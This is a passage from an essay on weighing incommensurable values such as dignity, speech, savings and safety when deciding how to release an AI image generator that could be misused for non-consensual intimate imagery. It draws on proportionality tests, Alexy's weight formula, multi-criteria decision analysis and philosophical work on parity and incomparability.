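Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, avoid part of this problem. They recommend estimating the impact and likelihood of each risk, but also adding qualitative assessments and involving people from different fields. They decline to propose a standard severity scale. Their list of risks places NCII in a category called "toxicity", alongside categories for weapons, cyber attacks and discrimination. Including NCII ensures that developers consider it, but "toxicity" better describes abusive language, because NCII is wrong due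 to the lack of consent, not how offensive the image is.

A category can affect what regulators require, as well as how they describe a harm. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) examines the European Commission's original proposal for its AI Act, which divided AI systems into four levels of risk. The proposal put systems that make deepfakes in the second-lowest level, where the main duty was to disclose that the content was artificial. Disclosure helps someone who might mistake a fake speech for a real one, but labels do not mitigate the harm of a sexual deepfake, as the DEFIANCE Act states.

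Orwat and colleagues argue that scoring risks to dignity or other basic rights requires contested moral choices. Someone has to decide what dignity means, which measure represents it, how to combine harms to different people and how much risk is acceptable. Experts disagree about all of these choices, and more data will not settle them. Under the Commission's proposal, companies would have made many of the choices themselves when they assessed their own high-risk systems. The final score would look technical, and the public might never learn that it involved moral choices.

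Severity scores are also an incomplete guide to whether to release a model, because they measure only harm. A model that saved ten million people money and led to an important medical discovery would get the same score as a useless model that people could misuse in the same ways. A developer could score benefits separately, but would then have to decide how many points of benefit make up for a point of harm.

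### Taboo trade-offs

Some critics object to putting any price on certain things. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, and that a price expresses only one of them, the one suited to things people may use and exchange. People call for respect, which rules out treating their claims as something that enough money could buy. On her view, pricing the wrong to a woman at $10 million misdescribes it as badly as pricing it at $600.

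In experiments published in 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that many people react strongly to such comparisons. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him for choosing the money. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once, as though even thinking about it was wrong. When the administrator instead had to choose between two sick children, other participants thought better of him if he took his time. Tetlock called the first kind of choice a taboo trade-off and the second a tragic one.

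These reactions do not show that the comparison is wrong. The hospital's other needs might include equipment that would save several children, and an administrator who refused to consider this would be failing them. Tetlock later argued that people can become more willing to accept a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a tragic one. A developer could exploit this by describing $500 million in savings as money that clinics could spend on patients, which would be misleading if most of the savings went to people who make pictures for fun.

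The experiments support part of Anderson's point, which is that making a calculation expresses an attitude towards the people in it. A woman who learned that a company had priced her humiliation at $80,000 and judged that worth accepting might reasonably feel insulted as well as harmed. If the company keeps the calculation secret, she avoids the insult but has no chance to object.

### Whether to state the trade-off openly

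Defenders of a single scale have a good reply to these objections. A developer that releases the image generator, expecting 5,000 victims and $500 million in savings, has accepted that exchange even if nobody wrote down a price, and one that withholds it has made ten million people pay more to protect the women. Refusing to calculate leaves the trade-off in place and makes the decision harder for others to examine. James DeLong made a related argument in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a reply to the political scientist Steven Kelman, who opposed putting prices on things that nobody buys or sells. DeLong thought cost-benefit analysis was a practical way to promote whatever values people hold, and he denied that using it commits anyone to the view that all values reduce to one.

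Calculation can expose waste. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on a safeguard that protects ten women and rejects another that would protect 400 for $1 million. The first costs $200,000 per woman and the second would cost $2,500. Anyone who cares about the victims should object, and a developer that found such calculations distasteful might never notice the mistake. But the comparison requires only the cost of each safeguard and the number of women it protects, so the developer can make it without putting a price on the wrong.

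Not every decision reveals a price. If the developer released the model mainly for the sake of research, we can infer little from the savings about how it valued the victims. Someone who withheld the model because she thought she had a duty to do so would probably still withhold it if the savings doubled. It would be odd to infer that her price per victim had also doubled, since she wasn't using one.

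The demand for openness is still good, but a single total is a poor way to meet it. Suppose a developer announces that a release will have a net benefit of $100 million. The release might save users $100 million and harm nobody, or it might save them $500 million and lead to sexual images of 5,000 women, if the developer counts the harm to each woman as $80,000. The public could judge the decision much better if the developer published the savings, the number of victims and its reasons for accepting the harm in return for the savings.

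## Weighing on several scales at once

A developer that lists a release's savings, victims and other effects separately still has to make one decision. Constitutional courts and government planners often face the same problem. Courts grade the harm to each right and then compare the grades. Planners score every option on several criteria and then decide how much each criterion matters.

### The four steps of proportionality

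Suppose a legislature bans open image generators because abusers use them to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and a developer challenges the ban on free speech grounds. An American court would mostly ask which legal category the case belongs to. Courts in much of the rest of the world would apply a test called proportionality, which *Rights in the Balance* (Mathews, 2021) describes as the dominant approach to human rights claims today.

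The court first asks whether the law has a legitimate aim, and protecting people from sexual abuse clearly is one. It then asks whether the ban is a suitable means to that aim. Courts usually require only a rational connection between the two, so the ban would probably pass even though older models would stay in circulation.

At the next step, necessity, the court asks whether the legislature could have achieved as much with a law that restricted speech less. If a rule requiring developers to filter their training data would protect women equally well, the ban fails, and the court never has to compare speech with dignity. Otherwise the court goes on to the last step and asks whether the damage to the right is excessive in relation to what the law achieves.

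A developer deciding whether to publish a model does not have to pass this test, but it can ask itself the question about necessity. If it could filter the data and keep nearly all the benefits, it has little excuse for publishing a version trained on unfiltered data, whatever those benefits are worth.

### Alexy's weight formula

The last step is the controversial one. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas claimed that there are no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges do it arbitrarily or by habit. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, Alexy (2003) answered him with a rule, some cases and a formula.

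According to Robert Alexy's rule, the more a decision harms one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He grades both the harm and the importance as light, moderate or serious. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, thought it obvious that tobacco companies could be required to print health warnings, because this interfered only slightly with their freedom to do business, while the health risks of smoking were grave.

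In a harder case, the Constitutional Court weighed free expression against dignity. The satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic army reservist a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple", and a lower court had ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court considered the damages a serious interference with free expression, because they might discourage the magazine from publishing satire. It ruled that "born Murderer" could not justify damages, because the magazine had given many people similar joke titles and the insult was therefore moderate at most. But it considered "cripple" a serious violation of the man's rights and upheld the damages for it.

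The formula adds two more factors to the degree of interference. One is abstract weight, or how important a right is apart from the case, since the right to life, for example, ranks above the general freedom to do as one likes. The other is reliability, or how certain it is that the measure will have the effects claimed for it. For each side, the court multiplies the three:

interference × abstract weight × reliability

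It then divides the first product by the second. The first right takes precedence if the result is above 1, and the second if it is below 1. Light, moderate and serious count as 1, 2 and 4, and Alexy uses the same numbers for abstract weight. Reliability is 1 if the factual claims are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are not evidently false.

A court might fill in the formula for the ban on image generators as follows.

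| | Developer's speech | Women's dignity |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Moderate: 2 | Serious: 4 |
| Abstract weight | High: 4 | High: 4 |
| Reliability | Certain: 1 | Plausible: ½ |
| Product | 8 | 8 |

The interference with speech is only moderate because the developer can still publish its research and offer the generator as a hosted service. The figure for dignity measures what women would suffer without the ban. That harm is serious, but it is uncertain how much of it the ban would prevent, because abusers could keep using older models.

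Eight divided by eight is 1, a stalemate in which, according to Alexy, balancing determines no result and the legislature has discretion. The court would therefore uphold the ban, but it would also have accepted a decision not to impose one. If the court considered the ban a serious interference with speech, the products would be 16 and 8 and the ban would fail. If instead good evidence showed that the ban would prevent most of the abuse, the products would be 8 and 16 and the balance would favor the ban.

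Alexy finds the same pattern in a German ruling on cannabis. The Constitutional Court upheld the prohibition although it considered the legislature's factual claims only plausible. If the two sides had equal abstract weight, the court must have considered the loss of liberty moderate at most. A serious loss would have counted for 4, while even the gravest danger to public health would have counted for 4 × ½, or 2, because the factual claims were only plausible.

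In *Una vez más*, Duarte objects that rules like Alexy's only limit what a legislature may decide, but the formula turns them into a ranking of principles. This objection matters least in a stalemate, where Alexy himself leaves the choice open.

### Does the formula need a common measure?

The legal philosopher Francisco Urbina thinks the last step is impossible. As Mathews explains, Urbina imagines someone choosing between a small, pretty house and a large, ugly one. She has a reason to buy either, but she can't judge one of them better overall, because size and beauty are different properties and no third property captures all that matters about both. Urbina would say the same of speech and dignity. A court can find that a ban harms speech moderately and protects dignity a great deal, but it grades each effect only in terms of the right involved, so the grades don't show how the harm to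 speech compares with the benefit to dignity.

Some judges share this worry. In 2014 Lord Sumption of the UK Supreme Court described proportionality as a balance between "two incommensurate values", in a case about a ban that kept an Iranian dissident from meeting British parliamentarians in person (Public Law for Everyone's *Human rights, proportionality and the judicial function* (2014)). In 2025 Lord Leggatt dissented from the same court's ruling on sanctions against a company whose boat the government had detained. *La racionalidad de la ponderación ante la objeción de «inconmensurabilidad»* (Machín Mezher, 2026) reports that Leggatt endorsed the objection as Urbina and others had stated it. In 2023 US Supreme Court Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett used a similar argument against a balancing test in American law.

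Alexy replies that courts compare how important an insult and a sum of money each are from the standpoint of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. He thinks comparison requires only this common standpoint and a scale such as light, moderate and serious. Urbina answers that the constitution created the conflict by protecting both values without specifying how much of one is worth how much of the other, so asking what is important "for the constitution" raises the same question again.

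Machín Mezher accepts that the constitution is not itself a measure, but thinks Urbina asks for too much. A student choosing between two teachers can grade each on how well they explain the material and how easy their assessments are, decide how much each quality matters to him, and reach an overall judgement. He does not have to treat clear explanation as a kind of easy assessment. People can still make such comparisons when they disagree about how important each quality is. Mathews adds that Urbina's argument would rule out comparisons that people can clearly make. A house's beauty depends on its proportions, colours and much else, so if different properties could never add up to an overall judgement, nobody could say which of two houses was prettier.

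These replies succeed against the claim that such comparisons are always impossible. Ríos Carrillo (2024) points out in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* that someone looking at two clouds can't measure either but can still see that one is the size of a house and the other the size of a car. In the same way, we can plainly see that prison is a greater loss of liberty than a curfew. He concedes that the formula assumes a common measure, but thinks that the measure can be imprecise and that Alexy's numbers only approximate it.

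That defence works when the differences are large, which they are not for the ban on image generators. In *On Apples and Oranges*, Borowski discusses Niels Petersen's objection that an arbitrary choice of scale can decide the result, as it can with severity scores. It does so here. If light, moderate and serious count as 1, 2 and 3, speech scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 and dignity scores 3 × 3 × ½ = 4.5, so the court strikes down the ban. If they count as 1, 3 and 9, speech scores 27 and dignity scores 40.5, so the court upholds it. The court's judgements about the case are the same in all three versions.

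Alexy prefers numbers that multiply at each step, and he illustrates why with the example of life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, judged on a finer scale with nine grades. If the grades are numbered from 1 to 9, the prisoner's liberty scores only 8 points more than the reason for the punishment. If the numbers double at each grade, it weighs 256 times as much, which fits the idea that grave violations of rights are far harder to justify than minor ones. The example supports multiplying at each step, but not any particular multiplier.

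He could also restore the tie by using the same multiplier throughout. If each grade of seriousness triples the number and each loss of certainty divides it by three, both products are 27. But then the tie depends on one grade less certainty exactly canceling one grade more harm. That is a moral claim that needs defending, and it is not obvious why it should be true.

Borowski replies to Petersen that the numbers only illustrate a result, and that a court needs to know which side is weightier, not by how much. He is right when one side is ahead on some factors and behind on none, because no choice of numbers can then reverse the result. But in the example, dignity is ahead on interference and speech is ahead on reliability, so the order of the grades alone doesn't settle the case. A court would do better to use the formula as a checklist and argue the last comparison in words. In *"Balancing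 as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, Kai Möller, another defender of proportionality, likewise treats balancing as a moral argument about how much of each value to protect.

### Scoring four ways to release a model

A proportionality test assesses one law at a time, whereas a developer usually has several options and more than two values at stake. Planners use multi-criteria decision analysis for such choices. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) recommends it especially when the criteria are a mix of qualitative and quantitative and can't be compared directly. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* describes the usual steps: analysts describe how each option performs on each criterion, remove any option that another matches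 or beats on every criterion, weight the criteria, and then test how much the result depends on the weights.

Imagine a developer with a model that can both reason about biology and generate images. It is considering four options:

- **Full release:** it publishes the weights without filtering the training data.
- **Staged release:** it filters out sexual images and dangerous biology, offers hosted access while it watches for misuse, and then publishes the weights.
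- **Hosted access:** it keeps the weights and sells access.
- **Gated download:** it gives the unfiltered weights to anyone whose application it approves.

The developer scores each option from 0 to 100 on four criteria, and it must first define the ends of each scale. On dignity, 0 means 5,000 more victims of NCII a year and 100 means no additional ones. On safety, 0 means an added one-in-a-million chance each year of an epidemic that kills millions, and 100 means no added chance. On economy and science, 100 means $500 million in yearly savings and all the research that open weights would allow. On speech and autonomy, 100 means that anyone may run, change and share the model without asking permission. All the scores in this example are invented.

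| Option | Dignity | Economy and science | Speech and autonomy | Safety from mass death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | 90 | 100 | 40 |
| Staged release | 60 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Hosted access | 80 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Gated download | 10 | 70 | 60 | 40 |

The gated download drops out before anyone discusses weights because full release dominates it, doing as well on dignity and safety and better on the other two criteria. The gated download's low scores for dignity and safety reflect the assumption that an approved user will soon leak the file. If the gate kept out even a few abusers, the gated download would score 11 on dignity and full release would no longer dominate it. But staged release would, because it is ahead by at least ten points on every criterion. The gated download would still drop out even if the gate raised its dignity score to 50.

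None of the other three dominates another. To choose between them, the developer multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. The table shows the totals for three sets of weights. Each set lists the weights for dignity, economy and science, speech and autonomy, and safety, in that order.

| Weights | Full release | Staged release | Hosted access |
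|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 60 | **70** | 62.5 |
| 0.1, 0.35, 0.45, 0.1 | **81.5** | 76 | 48 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 48 | 64 | **79** |

Each set of weights puts a different option first. Someone who had already chosen one of the three could therefore find weights to support it, so how the developer sets the weights matters a great deal.

### What a weight means

Weights for dignity and safety can't usefully be set by asking how important one is compared with the other, unless the question specifies how much of each is at stake. A person buying a car may care a lot about price, but if every car on her list costs between $20,000 and $20,100, price should hardly affect her choice.

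Swing weights avoid this mistake. The judge imagines an option that scores 0 on every criterion: 5,000 more victims, no savings or research, no freedom to use the model without permission, and the one-in-a-million risk. She then asks which criterion she would most like to swing from 0 to 100. Suppose she would rather spare the 5,000 women than make any other improvement. She gives that swing 100 points and rates the others against it, perhaps 80 for speech and autonomy and 60 for each of the remaining two. Dividing by the total of 300 gives weights of about 0.33 for sparing the victims, 0.27 for speech and autonomy, and 0.2 for each of the other two. With these weights, staged release scores 69.3, hosted access 62.7 and full release 56.

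Swing weights also show what the weights in the last row of the table imply. A judge who gives safety 0.7 and dignity 0.1 values removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an epidemic seven times as much as sparing 5,000 women each year. If the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, that risk is 2.5 expected deaths a year. Someone who fears much worse epidemics might accept these weights, but many people who would call safety "by far the most important value" would not. Equal weights aren't neutral either, since they treat all four swings as equally valuable.

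When the ends of a scale change, its weight should change too. If the developer set 0 on the safety scale to mean a risk of one in 10,000, every option would score above 99, because none comes near that risk. Safety would then stop affecting the result unless its weight rose about a hundredfold relative to the others. An analyst could keep a danger from affecting the result this way without changing any facts about it.

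The list of criteria can also change the ranking. Suppose the developer splits "economy and science" into two criteria, each with the same scores as before, and gives all five criteria equal weight. Full release rises from 60 to 66 and hosted access falls from 62.5 to 60, so full release moves ahead although neither option has changed. Dividing the original weight between the two new criteria prevents this. Double counting is harder to notice when criteria merely overlap, as when research that makes models safer counts under both science and safety.

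### When a good score makes up for a bad one

Adding up weighted scores lets a gain on one criterion make up for any loss on another. Under the second set of weights, full release ranks first despite scoring 10 on dignity, because it does so well on savings and free speech. Anyone who thinks rights limit such trades will object that the method should have ruled this one out.

The simplest answer is to apply the limits before scoring. If developers have a duty to take reasonable care that their image generators do not help abusers, then publishing an unfiltered generator breaches it, which rules out both full release and the gated download. The judge can then use weights to score the remaining options, much as a court turns to balancing only after a law has passed the earlier steps.

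Another answer is to build the limit into the comparison. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* includes outranking methods, some of which prevent an option from outranking another if it is much worse on any one criterion, whatever its other scores. If the judge set that limit at 50 points, full release could not outrank hosted access, which is 70 points ahead on dignity, or staged release, which is 50 points ahead. The judge still has to choose the limit, and a limit of 50 would not block an option that is 49 points behind.

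### Testing the weights

A sensitivity test shows how much a weight can change before another option ranks first. The next table starts from equal weights and changes one at a time, keeping the other three equal to each other.

| Criterion | Staged release comes first if the weight is | Below that range | Above that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | 0.06 to 0.45 | Full release | Hosted access |
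| Economy and science | 0 to 0.63 | None | Full release |
| Speech and autonomy | 0.12 to 0.50 | Hosted access | Full release |
| Safety from mass death | 0 to 0.40 | None | Hosted access |

Staged release does well here because it has no very low score. People who disagree about the value of savings could still agree on it, since it ranks first unless economy and science together get nearly two-thirds of the weight. A disagreement about safety is more likely to change which option ranks first.

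The scores need testing too. Staged release gets 60 on dignity because the developer expects filtering to reduce the number of victims to 2,000. With equal weights, it stays ahead of hosted access until that score falls below 30, which corresponds to 3,500 victims. The evidence that filtering reduces abuse comes largely from comparing versions of Stable Diffusion, so a developer should not be confident that the true figure is below 3,500. The developer would learn more from testing how easily people can retrain the filtered model than from discussing the weights again.

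### The ranking that survives every reasonable weighting

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a way to compare options without settling on exact weights. A judge collects all the weightings that seem reasonable and ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher under all of them. The result is usually a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

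If the judge allows any weights, including zeros, the partial ranking contains little more than dominance. Staged release ranks above the gated download, and full release is never worse than the gated download. The three remaining options can't be ranked against each other, because each comes first under some weighting.

But few people would defend all those weightings. A judge might reasonably refuse to give any of the four criteria a weight below 0.2, since each concerns something important. Staged release then beats full release under every remaining weighting. It also beats hosted access, except when safety has its maximum weight of 0.4 and the two tie at 68. The gated download always comes last. Only the order of full release and hosted access still depends on the weighting, and the judge doesn't need to settle it to make a choice.

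The judge may instead be sure of only one thing, that sparing 5,000 women a year is worth at least as much as any of the other three swings. That rules out both of the lopsided weightings in the earlier table. Staged release now leads full release by at least 6.7 points whatever the other weights are, and the gated download is still last. This one comparison, made without numerical weights, reduces the decision to staged release and hosted access. It doesn't rank those two, because hosted access wins if dignity counts for nearly everything and staged release wins if all four swings count equally.

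The judge still has to say which weightings are reasonable, and people will disagree about that too, but it is an easier question than which weighting is correct. Two people who would give dignity weights of 0.3 and 0.5 can agree that 0.05 is too low, and they may not need to agree on anything more.

### Do weights only postpone the single scale?

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that, for AI systems that have to act on human values, methods with several objectives "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". Such a system can keep several options, none of which dominates another, but when it acts it must pick one by using hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. The same argument applies to a developer choosing how to release a model.

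It is correct about the totals. A score of 70 is a quantity on a single scale, even if its unit is points rather than dollars, and anyone can work out the price it implies. A developer that objects to pricing women's dignity therefore still does so when it assigns weights. Suppose the economic criterion covered only savings, from nothing to $500 million a year. Equal weights would then value sparing 5,000 women at $500 million, or $100,000 each, which is the break-even price from the earlier example of an image generator. The weights that favoured full release would value each woman's protection at about $29,000.

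The objection does not apply to scoring or to checking for dominance, though, because neither needs a common unit. When the developer gives staged release 60 on dignity and 80 on speech, it is rating how close that option comes to the best possible result for each value, on that value's own scale. Chapman (2013) makes a similar point about law in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, arguing that measuring how fully a decision satisfies each value does not require the values to be commensurable. Checking for dominance involves comparing dignity only with dignity and safety only with safety.

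Partial rankings are in between, since they use weights but a judge can defend them without believing that any particular weight is right. As Martijn Boot notes, many philosophers believe that comparative weights should settle at least some conflicts of values. Others hold that no correct weights exist for values such as liberty and dignity. On their view, the lead of 70 to 62.5 that staged release has over hosted access under equal weights is falsely precise. But even they could accept that staged release is better than full release if it is much better for dignity and safety and only slightly worse on other scales, just as Mathews's buyer might accept a slightly plainer house with twice as many bedrooms.

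So the method is better at eliminating options than at picking the best one. The British government uses it in roughly this way. Its guidance on multi-criteria analysis supplements the section of its appraisal manual on long lists of options, and *MCDA for Complex Public Decisions* calls the government "wise but cautious" for using the method in public decisions but not in the final step, which involves monetary values. A developer has less reason to use monetary values in its final step, since a price would hide the disagreement about dignity that the separate scores showed. It could publish the scores, the range of weights it considered reasonable and the options that remained, and admit that the arithmetic did not determine its choice among those options.

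## What to do when no option comes out best

Suppose a company has built an open image generator that would save its users $500 million a year. The company filtered the training data and tested the model carefully, but it still expects abusers to make sexual images of 2,000 women a year without their consent. Its managers think any rate between $100,000 and $1 million per woman is a reasonable way to weigh this harm against the savings. The harm counts for $200 million at the lowest rate, which makes release better, and $2 billion at the highest, which makes refusal better. The managers have no good reason to pick one rate in the range, so they can't rank release against refusal. The figures here and below are invented.

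It is tempting to conclude that the two options are equally good and that the company might as well toss a coin. What Chang calls the small improvement argument suggests otherwise:

1. Release is neither better nor worse than refusal.
2. A slightly improved release, which saves users another $1 million and harms nobody else, is better than the original release.
3. The improved release is still not better than refusal.
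4. So release and refusal are not equally good. If they were, anything better than one would be better than the other.

When two options are exactly tied, a small improvement to one makes it the better choice. If two companies offer identical computers at the same price, a one-dollar discount makes one offer better. Release and refusal are not tied in this way, because another $1 million in savings would not make release better at every rate in the range. The savings would have to exceed $2 billion.

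### The middle range

Most pairs of options are easier to rank. In the example, release is better at every reasonable rate if it leads to fewer than 500 victims a year, and refusal is better at every reasonable rate if release leads to more than 5,000. People can judge more extreme cases without calculating. Nobody could defend releasing an image generator that saved its users $500 in total and led to 5,000 victims. If a model led to a cure for malaria and to one sexual image, which a website removed within minutes, few people would wish the developer had kept the model closed.

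Two options that differ in kind can still be easy to rank. Chang notes in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that achieving a lifetime goal does far more to make a life go well than enjoying a gourmet meal.

Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, describes two further conditions. Neither value can be definitely more important than the other, and the options must differ significantly in both values. A society with basic liberties and enough wealth is better than a richer one without those liberties, because liberty matters more than extra wealth. A society with much more liberty and trivially less equality is also better, other things being equal. Boot's hard case is a health service that can treat only half of 1,000 patients. Five hundred are seriously ill and would each gain one year of healthy life from treatment. The other 500 are less ill but would each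 gain two years. The first group has greater need, the second would benefit more, and neither difference is trivial.

The company's choice may still be hard, even though most people would say that dignity matters more than savings. Boot allows that a small amount of the more important value can be hard to compare with a large amount of the less important one.

Even a correct decision can involve a real loss, so regret is weak evidence that two options can't be ranked. When managers feel torn about releasing a model, one option may still be better.

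### Four explanations

The small improvement argument does not explain why release and refusal seem to have no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the four main explanations philosophers have offered.

The simplest explanation is ignorance, meaning that one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but nobody knows which. If the missing knowledge is factual, such as how well the filter works, the company should try to find out. But in the example the managers know how many victims to expect and are unsure only how much the harm should count, which more data on image generators would not tell them.

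John Broome thinks the cause is vagueness. "Better" may lack a sharp boundary, as "heap" and "bald" do. If so, release is better than refusal, worse, or equally good, but it is indeterminate which. It may also be indeterminate which option the company is justified in choosing. People often deal with vagueness by drawing a line. A legislature has to set a voting age even though no single birthday turns a child into an adult, and it can reasonably choose 18 as long as it applies the same age to everyone.

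Chang's own explanation is parity. She thinks neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and their achievements were too different to be exactly equal, but they can still be compared. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks a small change in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Her principle about small changes is intuitive, but it resembles the claim that removing one hair never makes a man bald, which leads to a false conclusion if applied enough times.

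Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that two things are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. If he is right, two careful developers could make opposite decisions about the same model without either making a mistake.

Joseph Raz holds that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is an offer of a large sum to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He does not say that companionship is worth more, and on his view someone who takes the money doesn't act against reason. His account fits the wrong done to women in sexual images less well, because a spouse who takes the money has chosen a different kind of life, while a developer cannot weaken a woman's claim by choosing to put a price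 on it.

| Explanation | How release and refusal are related | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Investigate, then act on its best estimate |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | Draw a reasonable line and keep to it |
| Parity | Comparable, but neither better, worse nor equal | Choose either, and perhaps commit to it |
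| Incomparability | No positive relation holds | Choose either, according to Raz |

Philosophers disagree most about the last row. Raz thinks the reasons for each option are enough to justify choosing it. Chang thinks a choice between incomparable options cannot be objectively rational, because no comparison between them supports it. Boot thinks a decision cannot be justified impartially and completely when it depends on weights that nobody can determine.

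### Can everything be compared?

Some philosophers deny that options are ever incommensurable. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue from the logic of words such as "better" and "healthier". If someone says that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, listeners infer that Kyle's is better. If the two papers were incomparable, the statement would be true but the conclusion false. The same inference seems to work for almost any comparative, including invented ones. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is that any two things that can be judged good at all are comparable.

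Their other main argument starts from the idea that something good is always better than something that isn't good. Imagine a long row of possible releases, each saving users $1 million more than the one before. The first is plainly not good, and the last plainly is. Somewhere in the row, a release that isn't good is followed by one that is. Refusal must be ranked against at least one of these two. If refusal is good, it is better than the release that isn't. If refusal isn't good, the good release is better than refusal. So at that point, $1 million makes the kind of difference that the small improvement argument rules out.

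A defender of incommensurability could reply that options on opposite sides of the line between good and not good can always be ranked, and that only options on the same side can be incomparable. But the same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and every other grade, so incomparable options would have to fit between many such lines. That seems arbitrary, because a trade-off between savings and dignity is just as hard near a line as anywhere else. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) rejects this argument and maintains that options can be incomparable.

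Dorr and colleagues explain the apparent gaps by vagueness, just as people who say that a man is neither bald nor not bald mean only that he is a borderline case. They do not rely on Broome's own argument for this view, because they think it rests on a false principle. Broome held, roughly, that if it is false that A is better than B, but not false that B is better than A, then B is better than A, and that the same holds for all comparatives. In their counterexample, a sculptor is halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, so it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is not lighter than the old bronze alone, and it is indeterminate whether it is heavier. It is also not heavier than the old bronze and the crown together, and it is indeterminate whether it is lighter. Broome's principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier than the old bronze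 and lighter than the two together, as if only part of the crown belonged to it.

The argument from ordinary language is strong evidence about the word "better" but weaker evidence about what a developer should do. Dorr and colleagues accept that philosophers could define a technical relation that has gaps. Elsewhere they argue that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do. If they are right, the company that releases its image generator may be making a mistake, but no investigation would reveal it because the boundary is vague. The company would still have to choose within the range of reasonable weights.

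### Choosing something that is not worse

Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a justified choice. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. When every pair of options has a ranking, the same options meet both standards. When releasing a model and refusing to release it are unranked, both are maximal but neither is optimal. A company that insisted on an optimal option could then justify neither choice, while one that followed Sen could justify either.

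Sen's standard still rules out many options. Suppose the company could save money by filtering carelessly, but this would lead to 3,000 victims instead of 2,000 and bring users no further benefit. The managers' range of rates puts that harm at between $300 million and $3 billion, so the careless release is also unranked with refusal. But it is plainly worse than the careful release, so it is not maximal, and the company cannot defend it on the grounds that it is not worse than refusal.

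Some philosophers defend a looser standard called satisficing, under which people may sometimes choose what is good enough even when something better is available. This can be attractive when choosing one's own salary or dinner, but it is much less so when the choice leaves other people worse off, as it would the additional 1,000 women here.

Maximal choice leaves the company free to pick either remaining option without a reason to prefer it. Chang thinks people can do better when options are on a par. She distinguishes given reasons, which come from the facts, from will-based reasons, which people create by committing themselves. Someone who finds law and music on a par may commit to music, and her commitment gives her a new reason to stay with it. A company could also commit to openness, and would then have a new reason to publish its next model.

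But the musician's commitment mostly affects her own life, whereas the company's also affects women who had no part in making it. A company's decision about what it wants to stand for gives them no reason to accept more risk. Commitment can therefore explain how a company should choose consistently, but only among options that harm to others has not already ruled out.

### Take the sugar

Few developers know exactly what a release will lead to, which makes it harder to choose between options they can't rank. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) discusses people who have no preference between two things even when one gets slightly better, an attitude that may feel like "tortured ambivalence".

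Suppose the company chooses one of two outside boards, A or B, to decide whether to release the image generator. It knows that one board favours release and the other favours refusal, but not which is which, and both possibilities are equally likely. Board B will also give $10,000 to a charity for victims of sexual images, whatever it decides.

| | If the first board favours release | If the second board favours release |
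|---|---|---|
| Company asks the first board | Release | Refusal |
| Company asks the second board | Refusal and $10,000 | Release and $10,000 |

Asking the second board seems obviously right, because it gives the same chances of release and refusal and the charity gets $10,000. But its outcome isn't better than the first board's in either column, because release and refusal are unranked and a small improvement such as $10,000 doesn't change that. The company can therefore be certain that asking the second board will not lead to a better outcome.

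Hare thinks people in this position should "take the sugar", which here means asking the second board. Others think they may ask either board. If the managers knew which board favoured release, they would have no preference between the two outcomes, so it seems reasonable for them to have no preference now.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that people should not always adopt the attitude they would have if they knew everything. For example, suppose one bet on a coin results in a release with the donation on heads and without it on tails, and another bet does the reverse. Anyone who saw the coin land would prefer one bet to the other, but before the toss there is no reason to prefer either.

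Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for taking the sugar. Their example uses an apple and an orange, which a person might be unable to rank, and poison, which is worse than both. The three states in the table are equally likely.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

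Each gamble differs from the one above only by swapping poison with a fruit between two equally likely states. Since everyone can rank poison below fruit, nobody should care about such a swap, so gambles 1 and 4 are equally good. Both give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. The two gambles then differ only in which of the other states gives the apple and which gives the orange, so nobody should care about swapping apples and oranges between equally likely states either. By the same reasoning, the company should not care which board favours release, and should decide based on the $10,000.

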